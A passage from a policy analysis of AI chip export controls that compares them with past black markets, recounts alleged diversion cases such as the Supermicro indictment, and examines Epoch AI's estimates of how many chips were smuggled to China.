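The trade moved several times as enforcement changed. China replaced Russia as the main source of contraband, and its annual CFC production grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency. The same briefing describes the first such case to reach a court in the European Union. A company had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, a related group of chemicals, over three years, and its director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* reports that the black market moved to South Asia and elsewhere when developing countries began their own phase-out in 1999.

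Governments did not agree on a licensing system for imports and exports until 1997, a decade after signing the treaty. The problem also returned with each new generation of refrigerant. *Illegal trade in refrigerants*, also by the Environmental Investigation Agency, estimates that illegal trade in hydrofluorocarbons, one of the replacements for CFCs, equalled 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade in the EU in 2021. The controls on CFCs were successful but still needed enforcement decades later. The paper estimates that illegal production and use of one CFC in China released 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes between 2012 and 2019.

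### The Khan network and its customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and Urenco did this by spinning uranium gas at high speed in tall cylinders called centrifuges. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and bought parts from European companies, many of which didn't need a licence to sell them. Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium within about ten years.

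Khan and his associates later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. As exporting countries tightened their rules, the network relied less on established suppliers for complete parts and had more of them made to order. A factory in Malaysia produced centrifuge components, workshops in other countries supplied electrical equipment, and companies in Dubai handled the shipping. Like other smuggling operations, the network used false paperwork and intermediaries, but it also had to teach customers how to use what they bought.

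Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the network's trade escaped detection. Most of what outsiders know comes from intelligence work, intercepted cargo, and inspections after the customers' programmes became public. In October 2003, American and European authorities stopped the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in early 2004.

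Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but inspectors found that it had assembled only small test groups of an older model and hadn't enriched any significant amount of uranium. It lacked important parts and enough experienced engineers. Iran received its first designs and components in 1987 but didn't announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Poor-quality parts, technical problems and a temporary suspension during negotiations contributed to the delay. By the time North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working centrifuge plant in 2010, it had already tested bombs made from plutonium.

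Export controls explain only part of these delays. They made parts harder to get, but the customers also struggled to make delicate machines work. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research that found access to weapons designs was often not enough to build a weapon. Libya had money and government support, but those weren't enough either.

### Chips for Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of semiconductors and many other electronic parts to Russia. Russia mostly needed ordinary chips for missiles, drones and radios, including types also used in household appliances. By August 2022, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had identified at least 450 foreign-made components, most of them from American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and military systems.

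Analysts have measured this trade with customs records, which list the goods, their declared value and often the manufacturer. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods important for weapons production in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the full-scale invasion. Much of it came through China and Hong Kong, with smaller amounts through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia's trade with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, its customs-union partners, also rose suspiciously.

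These figures understate the effect of the controls, because Russia paid more for each item. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by an average of 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other buyers. If prices across all of Russia's controlled imports had risen by 40 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean a 36 per cent fall in quantity (0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64). Quality may have fallen too, since buyers who depend on intermediaries can't always get the exact component they want.

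Russia's chip imports fell sharply in the spring of 2022, then recovered over the rest of the year as traders set up new routes. The methamphetamine market took a similar time to recover. Sanctions on intermediaries and pressure on banks later made payments slower and more expensive, but Russian factories still got enough chips to produce weapons in large numbers.

### How AI chips compare

The cases differ in several ways that affect how easily people can evade a control.

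| Good | Who makes it | How easy it is to trace | Main substitute | State-backed buyer | Resale at destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Almost anyone | Very hard | Home-made drinks | No | Illegal |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | A few large factories | Hard once repackaged | Other chemicals, imported drugs | No | Illegal for drug production |
| CFCs | Chemical companies | Hard, since legal and illegal gas look alike | Newer refrigerants | No | Illegal, except for recycled or stockpiled gas |
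| Centrifuge parts | Specialised manufacturers | Fairly easy for complete parts | Parts made to order | Yes | The buyer is the state |
| Ordinary chips for Russia | Many companies | Hard | Chinese or lower-grade chips | Yes | Legal |
| AI chips for China | Nvidia and a few rivals | Easy at first sale, harder later | Chinese chips, rental abroad | Partly | Legal |

Regulators' strongest advantage with AI chips is that few companies produce them. Alcohol is the opposite extreme, since anyone with sugar and yeast can make it. Nuclear technology lies in between. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

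But concentrated production did not stop traffickers from diverting methamphetamine ingredients. Nine factories made most of the world's supply, according to a newspaper series summarised in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. The chemicals then passed through many distributors, and traffickers who lost one supplier found others. They also switched to substitute ingredients and diverted shipments from both domestic and foreign distributors, according to an Office of Justice Programs summary of the American control effort. Nvidia's position at the top of the supply chain likewise helps control chips only if someone can track them through server makers and resellers.

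AI chips are easier to track than a gas or powder because each one has a serial number and can't be diluted or mixed with legal stock. They are also worth far more for their weight. CFCs sold for $20 a pound, or about $44 a kilogram. An eight-chip server weighs somewhat more than 100 kilograms and sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars, or thousands of dollars a kilogram. A smuggler can therefore make a large profit from a few pallets, where a refrigerant smuggler needed shipping containers. Prohibition suggests that if hiding a shipment costs about the same for any chip, smugglers will prefer the most powerful ones, which are the ones the controls aim to keep out.

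Ordinary chips bound for Russia are much harder to trace than AI chips, though they seem to be the closest match. Manufacturers sell them by the billion through distributors, often for a few dollars each, and a missile may need only a few dozen. A leading AI laboratory needs thousands of identical, recent chips in one place. A small supply that is enough for a missile factory would be useless for training a leading model, but it might be enough to run copies of an existing one.

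In both Russia and China, a trader who gets the goods across the border can sell them openly and legally, which a bootlegger or drug dealer could not do. In 2022 the Russian government legalised imports of many foreign goods without the trademark owner's permission. Legal resale probably makes the trade in chips cheaper and easier to organise than the older black markets.

The comparison with Russia is weaker on state backing. The Russian government needed chips for a war, so it had a strong reason to help importers. Beijing has been less consistent. It wants Chinese companies to have compute but also to buy Chinese chips, and its customs officers have turned away Nvidia products that Washington had approved. Grunewald and Aird thought potential smugglers included both agents the Chinese state directly supports and people it merely tolerates, and they expected the volume of smuggling to depend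 partly on politics within the party and the state. Direct help from Beijing could make smuggling much harder to stop, but the nuclear cases suggest it wouldn't remove the technical difficulties.

#### The comparison with uranium

The best-developed published comparison is with uranium. In an appendix to their paper, Sastry and colleagues compare producing chips to mining and processing uranium, and training a model to enriching it. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In both fields, a long and expensive process turns a physical input into something that can be useful or dangerous, and inspectors can measure important quantities along the way.

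They find the comparison encouraging because governments have managed nuclear material reasonably well for decades. Governments do this largely by recording who has the material, where it goes and what happens to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the records through inspections and remote monitoring. A similar system could track AI chips from the factory to the data centre.

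Sastry and colleagues also note where the comparison fails. Uranium is radioactive, so border officials can detect it and inspectors can match its emissions to its chemical properties, whereas chips give off no such signal. Enriched uranium also has a fairly narrow range of uses, while a capable model has many. And the nuclear system developed slowly, often in response to crises, so governments couldn't simply copy it.

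The most serious difference between nuclear parts and chips is that a trained AI model can be copied with almost no compute. A country that gets a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, so nuclear controls can still hinder it. Chip controls don't give the same protection once someone has stolen a model's weights or downloaded weights that the developer published, because that person doesn't have to train the model.

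Methamphetamine is a better guide to chip controls than uranium. When American laws made the drug's ingredients expensive, dealers imported the finished drug. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may likewise rent computing time abroad or use a model that someone else trained. Controls on chip sales alone don't prevent either.

### What made the effects last or fade

Restrictions reduced the quantity of a good despite heavy smuggling. Refrigerants are the clearest case, since even the higher estimates of smuggling were tiny compared with the fall in use. The methamphetamine evidence also supports a real but temporary reduction. Prohibition may have reduced drinking substantially or hardly at all, depending on how much weight one gives the cirrhosis data. For Russia, higher prices suggest that the quantity of chips fell by more than trade values alone indicate.

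In these cases, the effects of restrictions faded when buyers could find another supplier, route or version of the product. That took months for methamphetamine and for Russia's ordinary chips, because many companies could supply them and traders only had to change routes. It took much longer for nuclear customers, partly because they still faced other difficulties after getting the parts.

Restrictions lasted longer when they also covered the likely replacement. The 2006 cocaine rule is one example, if the studies are right about the cause. Governments eventually ended legal production of refrigerants in developing countries too, so smugglers lost their main source. For AI chips, the equivalent would be controls that covered several neighbouring countries and rental abroad as well as direct sales to China. The American rule of November 2026 goes in that direction, but it is too recent for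 its effects to be known.

CFCs were also easier to control than AI chips because demand for them shrank by itself. Users could buy a legal replacement that worked nearly as well, and they gradually scrapped the old air conditioners that needed CFCs. Demand for AI compute is growing quickly, so a smuggler who makes money today can expect more customers next year.

The two cases also differ in whether good substitutes help the policy. The Montreal Protocol aimed to end the use of a harmful chemical, so every refrigerator that used a different gas served that aim. American chip controls aim to limit what Chinese companies can do with AI. If Huawei learns to make chips as good as Nvidia's, smuggling will probably collapse, but the controls will probably also lose most of their effect.

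A temporary effect can still be useful. Fewer people went to hospital during the methamphetamine shortage, even though the market later recovered, and the long delay in Iran's nuclear program gave other governments years to negotiate. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may mainly affect when people gain access to an AI capability, rather than whether they do. On that view, the value of a chip control depends on how long it delays access and on what governments and developers do during the delay.

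## How AI chips are diverted to forbidden buyers

A smuggled AI chip usually leaves the factory as part of an ordinary order. It then passes through several companies, and the trade becomes illegal when one of them sends the chip to China without an American licence. Court records suggest that this can happen at almost any stage, and that people at the company that built the server may help.

### From the factory to the final user

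Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC makes them, and companies such as Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build them into servers that usually hold eight chips each. Large customers tend to buy directly from the server maker, while smaller ones tend to go through a distributor. An honest customer then installs the servers in a data centre and uses them or rents them out.

Whether a sale needs an American licence depends on the chip, the destination and the user. Until November 2026, an ordinary company in Malaysia or Thailand could buy advanced AI chips without a licence, which helps explain why so many alleged diversion routes pass through Southeast Asia. The seller has to find out who will use the chips, but gets most of its information from the buyer. If the buyer resells them, the seller may never learn of the next owner.

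Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have alleged a break at every link in this chain.

| Link | Normal role | Alleged break |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sells chips to server makers | An Nvidia manager in Taiwan helped to cover up exports |
| Server maker | Builds servers and checks customers | Supermicro managers got orders past its compliance team |
| Distributor | Sells to smaller customers | An Alabama dealer supplied a front company in Florida |
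| Permitted buyer | Runs the servers in a data centre | A Southeast Asian company posed as the user |
| Intermediary | Arranges payment and shipping | A Chinese businessman hid whom he was ordering for |
| Final user | Trains or runs AI models | Chinese customers, some with military ties, received the servers |

### Small resellers with front companies

Some smugglers work much like small electronics dealers. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes four men whom American authorities arrested in November 2025. The indictment centred on Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that despite its name never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors alleged that its two owners and an associate found customers in China, then ordered chips through Janford and another American company. The owner of an Alabama distributor with permission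 to sell Nvidia GPUs allegedly supplied some of the chips.

Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which allegedly contained 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s. The export charges carried up to 20 years in prison.

An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so 400 A100s have roughly the computing power of 125 H100s. A company could run a few copies of a large model on those chips, but a leading training cluster has thousands.

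Investigators stopped half of this group's shipments, but the share they stop across all small-scale smuggling may be different, because court records include only groups that were caught. Other American cases look similar. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares records from five prosecutions, which describe companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

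### Cloud companies that buy in bulk

A cloud company can order thousands of chips without raising suspicion, because renting them out is its business. It can then install some and pass the rest on to forbidden buyers. An inspector who visits its data centre will find working machines, and would have to count them to notice that others are missing. According to Grunewald and Aird's early estimates, this method is also much cheaper than placing many small orders through shell companies.

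Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, helps divert Nvidia hardware to Chinese buyers while presenting itself as an ordinary provider, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). They have not charged the company, which says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business".

Unlike a small reseller, a bulk buyer depends on a few large suppliers who know its name, so a supplier who becomes suspicious can cut off much of its stock at once. The largest American case is mostly about how people inside one supplier allegedly prevented such a cutoff.

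### United States v. Liaw

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of Supermicro, and Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The charges refer only to a "U.S. manufacturer", but Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that all three men were associated with Supermicro. The company pointed out that it was not a defendant.

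The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and no jury has heard the evidence.

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence for this.

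#### How much went to China

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which it gives a firm figure. If both figures are right, the total that reached China through Company-1 is somewhere between them, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

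The dollar amounts allow only a rough estimate of the number of chips. The servers contained B200s, H100s and H200s, and a B200 server cost roughly $300,000 in the United States in mid-2025. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers, with 13,600 chips in total. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the same announcement, so the estimate could be too high, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

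So a fifth of two years' purchases went to China in about three weeks. The rush came just after the US restricted the H20 in April, which fits the idea that a new restriction pushes buyers towards smugglers. But some of the servers that moved in late April had probably been ordered before the restriction, and the scheme had allegedly been running since 2024, so the restriction can explain only part of the rush.

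#### How the scheme got past inspections

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

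Servers worth $2.5 billion would have needed a lot of space and power. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, they would contain about 67,000 chips. If each chip drew as much power as an H100 in Amazon's announced cluster, they would need more than 80 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers for an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of these dummies during the scheme, after the real servers had left for China. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies, according to the department.

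If these allegations are true, the checks failed mainly because senior people wanted the sales. The compliance team knew enough to be suspicious, but Liaw outranked them and Chang could influence who did the audits. The inspections also tested the wrong thing, because a correctly labeled box may not contain a working server.

Supermicro presents itself as a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the men had deceived the company and broken its rules, and its independent directors began an investigation. The company's shares fell 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to Choudhury (2026) in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*.

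### Megaspeed and the second indictment

Prosecutors expanded the case on 8 December 2026 with a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier indictment, often to add defendants or claims. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang.

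Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Prosecutors say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department, as reported in AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

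American officials and suppliers were already suspicious of Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, Supermicro put a hold on it in late February 2025, and Nvidia stopped sales to it that June. Prosecutors allege that Liaw worked around Supermicro's hold. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports, based on the indictment, that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

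In July 2025, the month after Nvidia's ban, Liaw allegedly wrote to Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" At eight chips per server, that would be 2,048 chips. A ban on one company is easy to evade if the seller's own staff will accept the same order under another name. Liaw also pressed compliance staff to review suspicious purchases faster, according to AP's report on the indictment.

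The four men are in very different positions.

| Defendant | Role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71 | Supermicro co-founder | Pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53 | Former Supermicro manager in Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44 | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52 | Owner of a Chinese electronics company | Fugitive, probably in China |

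Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted three counts of conspiracy and one of obstructing justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026). Sun's plea is the best evidence so far that the scheme was real, though it does not prove what Liaw knew. The most serious charge against each defendant, conspiring to violate export controls, carries up to 20 years in prison.

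Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

Nvidia has said it found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

### The case in Taiwan

Taiwan is an important stop on both the legal and illegal routes, since TSMC makes the chips there and Supermicro ships servers through it. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid exports of AI servers to China. The nine included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

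The servers contained B300s, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. B300s are far more powerful than the A100s the Florida group allegedly sent. People inside the supply chain can get new hardware more easily than a front company, because they know when it will become available and which customers the seller will accept.

The Taiwanese case also means that American prosecutors are no longer the only ones pursuing chip diversion. Someone who handles diverted chips in Taipei now risks prosecution in a local court, which is a more immediate threat than an indictment in New York.

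### Why traders in China can sell openly

Resale inside China is legal there because China does not enforce American export rules. American prosecutors can charge a person in China, as they did with Shao, but cannot send officers to make an arrest.

Reporters from Gamers Nexus spent three weeks in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, where they met suppliers, middlemen, users and repairers, and they bought a smuggled GPU themselves. They also interviewed a smuggler in the United States. Their film shows that a determined stranger can buy one chip, though it doesn't show that a stranger could buy a thousand. Still, such a film would be very hard to make if the market had to hide.

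An open market makes smuggling less risky. A smuggler doesn't need to find the final user before buying the chips, because a trader in China will take them and resell them later. Buyers can compare prices, and the owner of an unwanted server can get some of the money back by selling it. Large companies that keep Nvidia hardware off their books for fear of sanctions can use chips someone else owns, which makes it harder to tell from company records who is using the compute.

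The openness also depends on Beijing, which could make resale much harder if it decided that smuggled Nvidia chips were hurting sales of Huawei's.

### What limits smuggled hardware

When American prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, Nvidia called unlawful diversion to China "a losing proposition", according to Choudhury. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems, but whether that makes them a bad purchase depends mostly on how many servers the buyer wants to run together.

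#### Repairs

Suppose each server needs a repair once every 500 days on average. The owner of ten servers would need one about every seven weeks, which an independent repair shop could probably handle. The owner of 1,000 servers would need two a day. Salvaging parts from other broken GPUs would be a slow and unreliable way to keep a cluster of that size running.

A rich buyer can solve part of this problem by ordering spares. Keeping one extra server for every 20 in use adds 5 per cent to the cost of the hardware, which isn't much for someone already paying 50 per cent more than an American customer. Spares don't replace the engineers whom Nvidia and the server maker would normally send to find a fault in a large system, but Chinese companies have capable engineers of their own, and many learned to run Nvidia clusters when the chips were legal.

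#### Power

The 13,600 chips that $510 million might have bought would need about 17 megawatts before cooling, if each drew as much power as an H100. That rules out an ordinary office or warehouse. In most of the world, such a large grid connection would make a hidden data centre easier to find. Electricity makes a smuggled cluster expensive to run, but in China it probably does little to expose the cluster, because the local authorities have no duty to enforce American export rules and the owner can apply for the connection openly.

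#### Mixed chips

A small reseller takes whatever chips it can get. The Florida group's four shipments would have contained three different chip models. In a large training run, all the chips usually have to finish one step before any can start the next, so mixing models leaves the faster chips idle until the slower ones finish.

If the ten supercomputers had contained eight H100s each, for example, a buyer could have combined 80 H100s with the 400 A100s. Each H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100, so the combined system would have the capacity of about 656 A100s. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the system performs like only 480 A100s, wasting more than a quarter of its capacity. Engineers can give the H100s more work, but they then have to tune the system for that particular mix of chips.

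Bulk diversion largely avoids this problem. A company can order hundreds of servers of the same model, which arrive new, with the fast links between their chips already installed. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the smugglers moved enough hardware in three weeks for a cluster of useful size. The hardware may have been split up, though, because the defendants' messages referred to several delivery locations in China.

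#### Is it a losing proposition?

Continuing sales are the best evidence against Nvidia's description. Chinese buyers had several years to find out how well unsupported servers work, and in November 2026 traders were still openly offering B300 servers at several times the American price. Some buyers may regret the purchase, but a product that regularly failed would not keep attracting customers at such prices.

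Nvidia also has reasons to play down the trade. It earned money from the original sale of most smuggled chips, and it lobbies for permission to sell more chips to China legally. The warning may still be accurate for a company that wants to train a leading model on thousands of chips, because every weakness of smuggled hardware gets worse as a cluster grows. It is much less convincing for a company that only needs to run a finished model. A few dozen chips may be enough for that, and a local repair shop can help keep them working.

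## How many chips have been smuggled to China

Court cases and news reports cover only detected smuggling, so any estimate of the whole trade includes a guess about the rest. An analyst can add up the chips that went missing from legal sales at the export end, or multiply the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Almost every smuggled chip passes through both ends of the trade, so the two totals should roughly agree.

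In April 2026 Epoch AI used both methods and estimated that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Counting from the export side

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It excludes shipments known to have failed. Two entries account for almost 90% of the computing power.

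| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers sold to Company-1 | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI puts the number diverted at between zero and 50,000. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, because most of them did according to the indictment.

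Epoch AI then keeps about 80 per cent of the total, to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of the trade that investigators and journalists have found. Its median estimate of that rate is about 25 per cent.

Using the middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro entry is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed entry is about 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000. The total is 191,000, and 80 per cent of that is 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000 H100-equivalents.

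Epoch AI's own median estimate from this side is 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Suppose that exactly 150,000 H100-equivalents are known to have arrived. The estimated total is then 150,000 divided by the detection rate.

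| Detection rate | Estimated total | Undetected part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 | 37,500 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from one number that nobody has measured. Varying it from 10 to 80 per cent makes the total vary almost as widely as Epoch AI's whole diversion estimate.

Epoch AI also gives two different 90 per cent ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, which in this example would be 187,500 using the main text's range and 250,000 using the footnote's.

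The median of 25 per cent draws on research into other hidden crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Like those crimes, chip smuggling leaves behind invoices and bank transfers. But American investigators can't search a warehouse in Shenzhen the way a tax office can demand a taxpayer's accounts.

It may also be a mistake to apply one detection rate to every case. An order for thousands of servers involves more people and paperwork than a suitcase of GPUs, so investigators are more likely to find it. If they found 60 per cent of the trade in large schemes and 10 per cent in small ones, the rough calculation above would give about 455,000 instead of 610,000. Small schemes would account for more than half of that total, though they account for only about a tenth of the known trade.

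### Counting from the Chinese market

Restricted chips are resold openly in China, so analysts can count the sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

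Based on reports like these, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips for the year.

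For 2025, it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, since fewer journalists had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sellers while the H20 ban was in force, because the Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months.

This side of the model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the model multiplies the number of sellers by the volume per seller, and both could be large.

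Counts based on sellers' claims can be too high or too low. Two shops may advertise the same server, or a trader may offer chips he hopes to find after a customer pays. A seller with a few large private customers may not advertise at all. CNAS added up the stock that sellers claimed in online listings in December 2024 and got around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

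### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averaged the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is close to the higher of the two estimates because both distributions have a long upper tail, and a very high value from either one pulls up the average.

In an exaggerated example, two estimates could each be 200, 500 or 2,000 with equal probability, so both have a median of 500. There are nine ways to pair a value from each estimate, and the median of the nine averages is 1,100.

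Averaging also narrows the range, since two independent estimates are unlikely to both be far too low. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate. But the two methods are not fully independent. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and journalists' access to smugglers affects both. If either method could be wrong altogether, a range of around 200,000 to 2 million better reflects the uncertainty.

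### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates were lower. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modeled smuggling by shell companies that bought small quantities from resellers and by real cloud companies that bought in bulk and passed on part of their stock. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate through 2025. Epoch AI dates Zakaria's work to April 2025, probably by mistake, since it builds on the CNAS figures published in June.

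Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

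The estimates differ more in the type of chip than in the number. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, and its estimate of their total computing power is 54 per cent higher. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

These three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took the design of its resale model and several input ranges from CNAS. All three also rely on much the same newspaper investigations, so if reporters met unusually large dealers in 2024, all three are too high. The diversion side of Epoch AI's model is the most independent part because much of it comes from indictments, but it depends heavily on Supermicro and Megaspeed.

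### Do the two largest cases overlap?

Epoch AI has double-counted any chips that appear in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed entries. In April 2026 it thought that Company-1 and Megaspeed were different companies, and that Megaspeed bought its hardware from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) supported the distinction, citing unnamed sources who identified Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Quartz (2026) noted that US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing.

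The December 2026 indictment makes the separation less clear, because prosecutors now allege that the defendants diverted Supermicro servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI would have counted a server twice only if it was included in both Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases and Megaspeed's recorded imports. A server that Company-1 bought and sent to China on Megaspeed's behalf would probably not appear among those imports, and so would be counted only once.

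The list could even be too short. The indictment alleges that more than 1,000 servers were ordered through a Japanese company, and that order may not be in either entry. If it was filled with eight-chip B200 servers that were then sent to China, it would add about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

At the other extreme, the whole Megaspeed entry might duplicate part of the Supermicro entry, which would reduce the list's total from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. The diversion estimate in the rough calculation, which already counts only half of the Megaspeed chips, would fall by about 29 per cent. That would reduce Epoch AI's diversion median from 530,000 to about 375,000. If diversion has 60 per cent of the weight, the combined median would fall to around 570,000.

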